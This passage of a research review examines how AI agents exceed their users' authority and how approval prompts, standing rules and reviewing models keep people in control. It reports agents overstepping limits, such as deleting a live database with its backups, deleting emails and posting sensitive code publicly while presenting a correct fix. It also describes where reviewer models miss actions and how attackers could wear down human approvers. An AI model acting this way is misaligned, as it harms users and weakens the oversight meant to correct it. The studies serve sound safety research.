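Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts, published between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where agents had not done what their users expected. They used a language model to classify the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. In 13.0% of the failures, the agent violated an explicit instruction. In 11.5%, it did not follow the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. Another 7.5% involved work outside the task, and in 4.2% the agent took a consequential step without asking.

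Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of the total over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions while people gave them larger tasks. The share could also have fallen without any improvement. For example, if complaints about instructions stay at 30 a month while all other complaints rise from 70 to 120, the share drops from 30% to 20%. The share of complaints about agents that wasted resources, ran on without progress or stopped too early grew.

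These percentages aren't failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the same users delegated without trouble. People are also more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating, and most of the busiest communities in the sample were about coding. The classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. Mittal and colleagues' 73 survey participants also reported which failures they had experienced, and their answers were almost unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit.

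Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents, drawn from two public collections of AI incidents, that involved an agent and the people using or encountering it. They identified 12 kinds of failure. The table lists the six most relevant to control, and one incident can count under several. Autonomy is low if the user was involved in each thing the agent did, and high if the agent took the lead.

| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
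|---|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| There was no time to stop a visible failure | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or repair the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

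Users ran out of time to stop an agent mostly when it had high autonomy. In one case, a coding agent running in Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Most people could not have read what it was doing and typed a stop command in that time, even if the agent would have obeyed it.

These counts can't give failure rates either. The collections include only incidents that someone made public, so they favour severe harm, consumer products and events that English-language journalists cover, and rarely include failures that companies deal with privately. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all. And since nobody counts the successful uses of these agents, the total number of uses is unknown.

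### How often agents overreach in tests

Researchers can calculate how often agents exceed their instructions in a controlled test because they know how many tasks they set. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. For each task, they specified what the user asked for, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would go beyond the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but has no permission to post there from the user's account.

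Zhang and colleagues tested agents built on four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). The agents could always finish a task without overreaching, but nothing technically prevented them from overreaching. They took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness.

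Agents sometimes completed the task but exceeded their instructions. Of the successful runs, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. In the forum task, one agent posted sensitive code publicly and then gave the user the correct fix. A user who looked only at the fix would have thought everything had gone well.

Overall, agents overreached at nearly the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, they overreached more often under pressure from ordinary circumstances (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%).

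Some of the unauthorised actions did no direct harm. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes a few promotional ones without asking. She needed none of them, but the decision was hers. Other researchers call the resulting dissatisfaction delegation regret. Across 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action was harmful, the rates of unauthorised action were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A test for damage alone would miss many of these cases.

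Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built the tasks around situations known to cause overreach, and everyday requests may contain far fewer of them. The rate could also be too low for some uses. The researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, and they limited each run to five minutes, which left little time for a rule to drop out of the context window.

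How clearly the user states limits can matter a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests such as tidying a folder. One folder contained two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of four agents deleted the password file.

One study compared two prompts for each of 76 tasks, identical except that only one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Without that statement, the rate of overreach by the agent Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when it ran on the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much smaller in a broader set of tasks that also varied in other ways (only 2.6 percentage points with GLM-4.6). Stating the limits seems to help, but the 17-point difference probably comes from tasks that were unusually sensitive to whether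 the prompt stated them.

The software around the model mattered even more in Qu and colleagues' main test of 500 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The researchers had turned off the permission checks, so the Claude Code figure doesn't describe the product with those checks on. In a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic scoring marked as overreach were not overreach, and these errors were all in one type of task.

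Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands but found little difference between harnesses, with average rates from 18.1% to 19.7%. They gave every harness the same task tools and a simulated user it could contact, which may have removed some of the differences that Qu and colleagues measured. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so neither shows how much a user would gain by switching products.

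A third test, *SNARE* (2026), reports overreach in 19.51% of coding tasks. The similarity to the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues found is probably a coincidence, because *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to draw out overreach, so its rate depends partly on how well the adaptation works.

Agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues overreached less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% versus 21.6%). The link remained after accounting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. However, the researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask, so the questions may not have caused the whole difference. The simulated user also answered every question and refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, which a real user might not do.

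## Step-by-step direction compared with handing over the whole task

The practical argument for step-by-step direction is that an agent that misreads or exceeds an instruction can do less damage if the user sees each action before the next one happens. This depends on people noticing mistakes when they look for them. Experiments that divide tasks between people and machines give some idea of how often people notice, and of whether the extra involvement makes them feel more in control.

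### How much the machine does

Some laboratory work on automation measures the feeling of control rather than the quality of the result. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports the flight-simulator study mentioned in the first section, in which binding weakened as the computer did more. According to the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants resolved a conflict between aircraft by choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. Across four levels of automation, the computer took over more and more of these steps.

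In this study, binding was also related to how much agency participants reported, but the two measures don't always move together. When people worked with the artificial partner Bobby, for example, reported control fell while binding rose.

A little help from a computer may not reduce people's sense of control. Coyle and colleagues found that mild assistance with steering a mouse pointer did not reduce binding, but greater assistance did. However, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, found a difference even when the computer only prompted people to act. They assigned 180 students to one of three conditions: pressing a key whenever they liked to produce a tone, pressing it after an alert from the computer, or watching the computer trigger the tone. The students then reproduced the interval of 1,250 to 2,250 ms before the tone.

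Students who acted freely made the interval 29 ms too short on average. Those who waited for the alert made it 31 ms too long, and those who watched made it 84 ms too long. The students also had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The heavier memory load made a reliable difference only after an alert, when it raised the average error from 2 to 61 ms.

The alert condition partly resembles clicking "continue" whenever an agent pauses. In both, the person performs the action but the machine sets the timing. If the result also applies to approving an agent's steps, people who do so while thinking about something else might feel little agency over what follows. However, the differences were small compared with the variation in the estimates, and participants did not have to judge whether an action was right.

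The number of choices may matter too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people and automated agents, describes an experiment in which participants had the strongest sense of agency when they had the most alternatives and the weakest when they had only one. A task split into many steps still offers very little choice if the user can only press "next" at each one.

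*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails. But experiments with tones and brief intervals can't show whether people who direct more of the steps get better results.

### Breaking a data analysis into pieces

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared step-by-step direction with whole-task delegation in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, a study in which 18 people used three versions of an AI data-analysis tool. It is still one of the most direct comparisons of the two approaches, though it is partly dated. Its starting point was the ChatGPT data-analysis feature of the time, and current models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that participants had to find.

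The conversational version attempted the whole analysis at once, and the user could then ask for changes. The stepwise version stopped after each step and showed its assumptions and the matching code, and the user could edit either before going on. The phasewise version listed its assumptions about every relevant column of the data, then its complete plan, then all the code, and the user could edit each.

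Every task contained two problems that the AI would get wrong without help. In one, participants asked for the five highest-rated products by Nivea. The AI didn't recognise that the brand appeared under several names, and it didn't extract the ratings properly. Each participant did two tasks with each version, which gives 36 attempts per version:

| Outcome | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
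|---|---|---|---|
| Not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Participant said it was finished, but an error remained | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Felt control | Lowest | Higher | Higher |

People felt significantly more in control with both versions that divided the task than with the conversational one, and found it easier to check the work and step in when something was wrong. The number of errors they missed and the time they took did not differ reliably, and too few tasks went unsolved to compare the versions on that measure. People felt significantly more overwhelmed by information with the phasewise version than with the conversational one.

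The high success rate overstates how well participants did on their own with each of the three versions, because when they wrongly thought they had finished, the researcher pointed out the remaining problem and let them continue. Without that help, they would have accepted a wrong answer in 31 of 108 attempts. Participants missed fewer errors with the stepwise version (8) than with the conversational one (13), and a study this small could easily fail to detect a real improvement. But even when they went through the analysis one step at a time, participants missed errors in more than a fifth of their attempts.

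Participants' comments help explain the difference in felt control. One said they "were not scared" to change a step because it was only a couple of lines of code. Another had tended to accept the conversational tool's assumptions without question, but became more critical when they could edit them. Others preferred conversation because they had a clearer idea of how a new prompt would affect the result, or because they wanted to see an answer before deciding what to change.

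The stepwise version also restricted what people could do. It didn't show upcoming steps, so they had to commit to each step without knowing how it would fit with the next. If they changed an early step, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded their later edits, so some participants avoided correcting early steps. Kazemitabaar and colleagues note that they recorded perceptions of control and leave measuring actual control to future research.

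### Planning and carrying out a task with an agent

A larger experiment the following year separated involvement in the plan from involvement in the actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. An agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action.

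Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Some could approve each action, ask for a different one or specify it themselves. Others could do both, and a fourth group could do neither. The percentages below show how often the agent produced the correct result on three of the tasks and on all six together:

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
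|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting and changing alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The overall differences were not statistically reliable, but the separate tasks show why involvement can help or do harm.

In the currency task, the agent's plan put both exchanges into one step. Since each step became a single action, the agent always missed one exchange unless somebody split the step. Most people who could edit the plan didn't. People who could only check each action before approving it couldn't add the missing one, even if they noticed the problem, because the error was in the plan, which they couldn't change.

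The alarm task began with a correct plan, and some participants made it worse. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average quality of the plans slightly but reliably.

The trip plan was also correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check the agent's actions, success rose from about 5% to about 23%. They corrected roughly a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have failed and let the other errors through.

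Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who edited the plan were less confident in it, and people who checked the actions were less confident in how the agent carried them out. This lower confidence didn't help them spot the failures, and all four groups were about equally good at judging when to trust the agent. For the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of people in any group judged correctly whether the plan was trustworthy. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

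The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those behind current agents. Even with a perfect plan, it got about a third of the tasks wrong. Better models make fewer errors, but they may also write more convincing plans, so people may not catch a larger share of the errors that remain. He and colleagues measured trust and confidence but didn't ask people how much control they felt, so their results can't show whether the extra involvement increased that feeling.

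### What checking each step gains and costs

Suppose a user divides a job into 20 instructions, and the system interprets each one correctly 97% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it interprets all 20 correctly is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Although the system looks reliable at each step, it would misinterpret at least one instruction in nearly half of such jobs.

Splitting a task into steps doesn't help in itself, because the system can misread each instruction. If it would understand a one-sentence description of the whole task 90% of the time, it would have to interpret each of 20 separate instructions correctly about 99.5% of the time to do as well. The benefit has to come from the user seeing and correcting mistakes along the way.

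Let *c* be the share of mistakes the user catches and corrects, and *s* the share of correct steps that the user spoils by changing them unnecessarily. The chance that a step ends up right is then:

0.97 × (1 − *s*) + 0.03 × *c*

If each check takes 15 seconds, checking all 20 steps takes five minutes:

| Checking | Chance that all 20 steps end up right | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0 minutes |
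| Catches 80% of mistakes, spoils nothing | 89% | 5 minutes |
| Catches 20% of mistakes, spoils nothing | 62% | 5 minutes |
| Catches 80%, spoils 1% of correct steps | 73% | 5 minutes |
| Catches 20%, spoils 1% of correct steps | 50% | 5 minutes |

A careful user gains a lot from the five minutes of checking. A user who catches only a fifth of the mistakes, as people did in the Japan task, gains little. Because correct steps are much more common than mistakes, this user ends up worse off than with no checking if they also spoil one correct step in a hundred. Checking is worthwhile for them only if they spoil fewer than about 0.6% of the correct steps.

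As systems improve, finding each mistake takes more checking. At 97% accuracy, there is one mistake in every 33 steps, which takes about eight minutes to find. At 99.9%, there is one in every 1,000 steps, which takes more than four hours. Few people would stay attentive that long with almost nothing to find.

The calculation also depends on mistakes being independent. If the system misunderstands something that affects every step, such as what the user means by "old", it may get all 20 wrong. In the extreme case, it has a 97% chance of getting everything right and a 3% chance of getting everything wrong. One question at the start would then prevent as many mistakes as checking all 20 steps.

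An early check is more useful when later steps build on earlier ones. If nobody notices a mistake in step 3 of a 20-step task until the end, the 17 steps after it could have to be redone. But if the steps are separate and easy to undo, the user could review and correct the finished work instead, and checking along the way is better only if mistakes are easier to see one step at a time.

Some mistakes also matter more than others. Suppose only three of the 20 steps are impossible to undo. Without checks, the system has a 9% chance of getting at least one of them wrong. Checking just those three takes 45 seconds, and a user who catches 80% of mistakes reduces the risk to 2%. The user can repair any mistakes in the other 17 steps later.

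### When more hands-on work feels like less control

The user may also do most of the work while the AI chooses which tools to offer. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents Atelier, an image editor that works this way. If someone asks for a "more dramatic" picture, Atelier might offer sliders for contrast and lighting, set to suggested values. The user can move, remove or combine them.

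Twelve people with at least intermediate editing experience edited one photograph with these AI-composed controls and another in the same editor without them, choosing every adjustment themselves. Both versions could use AI to select objects and fill in parts of an image, so the main difference was whether the AI or the participant chose the controls and their starting values.

Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the AI-composed controls overall, and the twelfth rated the versions equally. But on average, they rated their sense of control lower with the AI's help. When asked to compare the two directly, six felt more in control without it, three felt more in control with it, and three saw no difference. The drop in the ratings was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) in a small study with many comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

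With the AI's help, people felt less in control on average, even though they did more by hand. They made an average of 26 manual adjustments a minute with the AI and 11 without it, in about the same total time. On average, they accepted only 35% of the AI's proposals unchanged.

Amin and colleagues suggest that people controlled how to adjust the AI's proposals but had less influence over how it arrived at them. One participant said he got "a little hooked" on the AI's suggestions and used his own brain less. Others felt that the suggestions widened their options, or that they kept control because they could remove anything they disliked. Seven participants felt the finished image was equally their own work with or without the AI's controls, four felt it was more their own without them, and one felt it was more their own with them.

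In the data-analysis study, by contrast, people felt more in control when they edited what the AI proposed. But the alternative in that study was a complete answer from the AI, while in Atelier it was choosing every control oneself. Editing an AI's proposals may make people feel more in control than if the AI does everything, but less than if they decide everything themselves.

### Delegation regret

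An agent can do a task well and still leave the user unhappy that it did something they wouldn't have authorised. The term for this, delegation regret, comes from *Assistant or Actor?*, a study in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for five tasks. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent as broad as this one. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5:

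| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email, and they wanted to approve its actions far more than in any other task. All 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One thought this was risky but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

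The assignment check was meant to have the highest stakes, but students trusted the agent with it almost as much as with the schedule. The researchers therefore suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone aren't enough to make them do so. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. In the assignment task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. Students also gave the agent its lowest ratings on the email, which may explain some of the lost trust. The low ratings are less likely to explain why students wanted the agent to ask first, since several said the email was good.

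The email is also a borderline case of delegation regret, because sending it was part of the task. One student admitted telling the agent to send it "once written", but still thought it should have waited for a review. He regretted not seeing the text before it was sent, since he might have wanted to add or remove something. People may therefore want to check an action before it becomes final, even when they asked for it.

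The schedule task produced a milder form of the same reaction. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder. They could easily delete the file, and the schedule was useful, so telling them about the file would probably have been enough.

Students clearly wanted to give approval for the email more than for the other four tasks, but their ratings of how much supervision a task needed didn't differ reliably between the five. They seemed to want to approve the email once before it was sent, without having to watch the agent read their notes and choose its wording. The next section covers whether people make good decisions when asked for this kind of approval.

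### Users who want the wheel and users who don't

No single step size would suit everyone. In interviews with people new to agents, Shome and colleagues found both a preference for manual control and the view that having to take too much control undermines an agent's value. They don't report how many people held each view, so the study doesn't show which is more common.

When making slides, some participants wanted to be involved in the design of each one, while others were happy for the agent to write an outline and build the whole presentation. One participant said he normally built the parts of such work "as independent units on my own". Another was annoyed when Operator asked her to take over the browser. She only had to sign in, but she thought the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

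The same person may also want to hand over more or less at different points in one task. Many participants planning a holiday wanted to choose the flights themselves, because their preferences about price, stops, times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another. Explaining these preferences to the agent seemed harder than picking a flight. For decisions like these, direct control can be easier as well as safer.

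Students' preferences varied similarly in a screening survey for *Assistant or Actor?*. Of the 64 respondents, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system and 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help. Only 6% preferred full delegation, and 5% wanted full manual control. Most were computer science students who used AI tools daily, so unfamiliarity with technology doesn't explain their caution.

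Even people who want to work in steps may find that the agent doesn't let them. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants typed only the first step of a task, intending to continue from there. The agents treated that step as the whole task and went ahead, which left these participants feeling trapped. Small corrections could also be slow. One participant felt that removing a block of text from a slide took longer than creating the other seven slides, and several people thought starting again would be quicker than asking for an edit. A system like this offers little step-by-step control, even though the user can type a new instruction at any time.

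### When finer steps help

The strongest reason to divide a task is that part of it is hard to undo. Stopping before sending, paying or permanently deleting can prevent harm that a later check would only discover. It also addresses the regret that students felt about the email. The rest of the task doesn't need the same stops.

Finer steps also help when the user can spot a mistake in a small piece of the work and correct it. In the Japan task, people could compare the alternative itineraries with the original request, and some caught the agent's error. In the currency task, people who saw only the actions couldn't repair the plan. Showing more steps without letting people change the faulty part gives them extra work and perhaps a false sense of control.

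Small steps also make sense when the user is still working out what they want. A photographer who moves a slider may discover a look they couldn't have described beforehand, just as Shneiderman's team found an unexpected pattern by exploring a plot. Someone who wants a weekday alarm at 7:30 would discover little by approving the plan, and might make it worse.

For work that is repetitive, reversible and usually correct, approving every step mostly adds effort. If an agent proposes to delete 2,140 old emails and the user spends five seconds on each, the job takes about three hours. The user could instead agree on what counts as old, let the agent move the messages to a folder, and check 100 of them at random, which takes about eight minutes. If 3% of the emails were selected by mistake, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, though the user still has to recognise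 it. A sample could also easily miss a single important message, such as a contract, so it would be sensible to keep the folder for a while before deleting anything permanently.

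## Whether approval prompts and standing rules keep people in charge

Stopping an agent before it sends an email or deletes a file helps only if somebody then makes a good decision. Most commercial agents show the user an approval prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse the action. The alternatives are to let a second AI model decide or to set a rule in advance.

### Three ways of giving permission

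With action-by-action approval, the agent needs the user's permission before doing anything that could have consequences. The user sees the actual recipient or amount, and can refuse an action that nobody thought to prohibit. This requires constant attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company's coding agent needed approval for every file change and command by default, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

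With model review, a second model checks each action, lets the safe ones through, and blocks the others or passes them to the user. Boredom doesn't affect its checks, and the user is free to do something else. However, the user has to rely on a model's judgement of what they authorised.

With standing rules, the user decides in advance whether the agent may take a certain kind of action freely, only after asking, or never. One decision can cover hundreds of actions, and the user makes it before they feel pressure to say yes so that a half-finished task can continue. If the software enforces the rule, the agent can't lose it the way OpenClaw apparently lost Summer Yue's instruction. But users have to write the rule before they know which cases it will cover.

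Products often combine these arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code enforces a rule that prohibits an action even when the user has switched off the other checks, and a rule that requires asking the user still produces a prompt when a model is reviewing everything else. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model that users could barely see or control.

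### A simulated day with an overreaching assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the three arrangements using data from 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to preparing for a flight. Eleven of the actions were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

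One group allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. In the model-review group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand and passed ten of them to the user, including all seven acts of overreach. Because users saw all the overreach, this condition tests what people do when they see fewer routine prompts, and is weak evidence of how well models review actions. In the standing-rules group, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

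| Outcome | Action-by-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the adjusted analysis, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which meant about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions in every group.

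The rules themselves let little through. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 acts of overreach that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 when the assistant asked them. They were also more willing to approve each of the seven actions than people in the other groups:

| Share of prompts approved | Action-by-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
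|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

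The prompts people saw depended on their own rules, which could explain part of the difference. Anyone who chose "never" didn't see prompts for the actions they would have been most likely to refuse. But even if people had refused every action their rules settled in advance, they would still have approved 133 of 245 acts of overreach, or 54%, compared with 40% under action-by-action approval.

Yan's data can't show why people approved so much. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out harmful actions, or taken the prompt itself as a sign that the assistant was behaving well. Some had changed their minds since answering questions, before the simulation, about what an assistant should do on its own. In 56 cases, people had said "never" to an action, later chose "ask" for its whole category, and then received a prompt for that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

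Choosing "ask" also postponed decisions that people could have made earlier. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. People couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Most of those 23 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and messages.

### What the control ratings mean

Afterwards, people rated how much in control they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were high in all three groups and didn't differ reliably, even though people with standing rules let through much more overreach. The groups may have been too small for a modest difference to show.

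These people weren't necessarily wrong to feel in control. They could refuse anything the assistant asked about, so they had much the same power as the other groups but used it less. Someone who reads an offer of $12 travel insurance and accepts it has arguably authorised the purchase, even though it wasn't part of the original request. The assistant's actions also matched people's earlier preferences about as well under standing rules as under model review. The study does show, though, that feeling in control doesn't protect people from unrequested actions.

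The simulation took about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk. Yan, the only author, registered the analysis in advance but later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group, so not everyone was assigned to a group at random. Among people recruited before then, the gap was 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had standing rules. The four categories were also broad. Someone who wants an agent to delete duplicates but keep old records can't express this in a single deletion rule, so they might choose "ask".

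### How approving becomes a habit

Many real users see far more than eighteen prompts. When something keeps happening without consequences, people respond to it less and less, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who has allowed fifty harmless commands in a row expects the next one to be harmless too, so reading it seems a waste of time. People who work on agents usually call this approval fatigue.

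Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" because the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. People seem to ration their attention, since 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported and may overstate how careful people are.

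Anthropic's usage data avoid that problem but are harder to interpret. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose three in every 100 proposed commands are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused three at random and caught, on average, only one harmful command in 33. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they don't approve everything out of habit. This fits Anthropic's finding that users make most planning decisions and few execution decisions. However, users may reject a plan just because they want a different one.

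Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Claude Code's reviewing model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

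The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting their own files. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and used the result to justify making it the default. The change during the sessions is better evidence of habituation. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

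If attention does decline like this, asking more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a tiring reviewer, not human participants. As a rough illustration using the testers' rates, suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which four are dangerous and spread evenly. A user who reviews all 200 might catch 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 and 5% after that, or 0.32 a day on average. If a filter instead passes on only the 20 riskiest actions, including three of the four dangerous ones, a user who catches 17% of those stops 0.51 a day. The user catches more with a tenth of the prompts, even though one dangerous action never reaches them. In both cases, more than three of the four dangerous actions still go through on average.

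Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Rules that allow too much

Yan's participants mostly refused to commit themselves in advance, but many programmers do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program to run. Since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, a rule like that is almost as permissive as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

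Timing probably explains much of the difference. Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, while programmers can write theirs after seeing hundreds. Someone who writes a rule to stop the interruptions may be acting more from fatigue than from trust. Salerno and colleagues warn of the same problem in software that learns from past approvals. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explores a system that predicts which data a user would share. If such a system learned from hurried clicks, it would base later permissions on them.

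Programmers' rules also tend to name a tool without describing its consequences, and approval prompts have the same fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

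Yan's four categories describe consequences, which people can understand more easily, but software then has to work out which category each tool belongs to. Yan tested a model on this task separately. With a "never" rule in place, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others, so a "never" rule in a real product would sometimes let through tools it was meant to block.

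### Letting a model decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the reviewing model works. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read information go ahead without review. Most other actions get a quick check that leans towards blocking, and any it flags get a slower check with more reasoning. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

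On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Like the agent, a reviewing model has the difficulty of working out what a short request allows. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately unclear about scope or risk, and Yan notes that it missed some unauthorised actions there too.

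Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and people doing risky work may prefer to approve actions themselves.

Auto mode became available in March 2026, and Anthropic started making it the default in August. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. Few of the paid testers did this, but some users surely do.

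Model review may protect people better than the approvals they give when they are tired, but it also leaves them with fewer decisions. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed, and the software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user might never learn what the agent tried to do or what it did instead.

### When permission settings mislead

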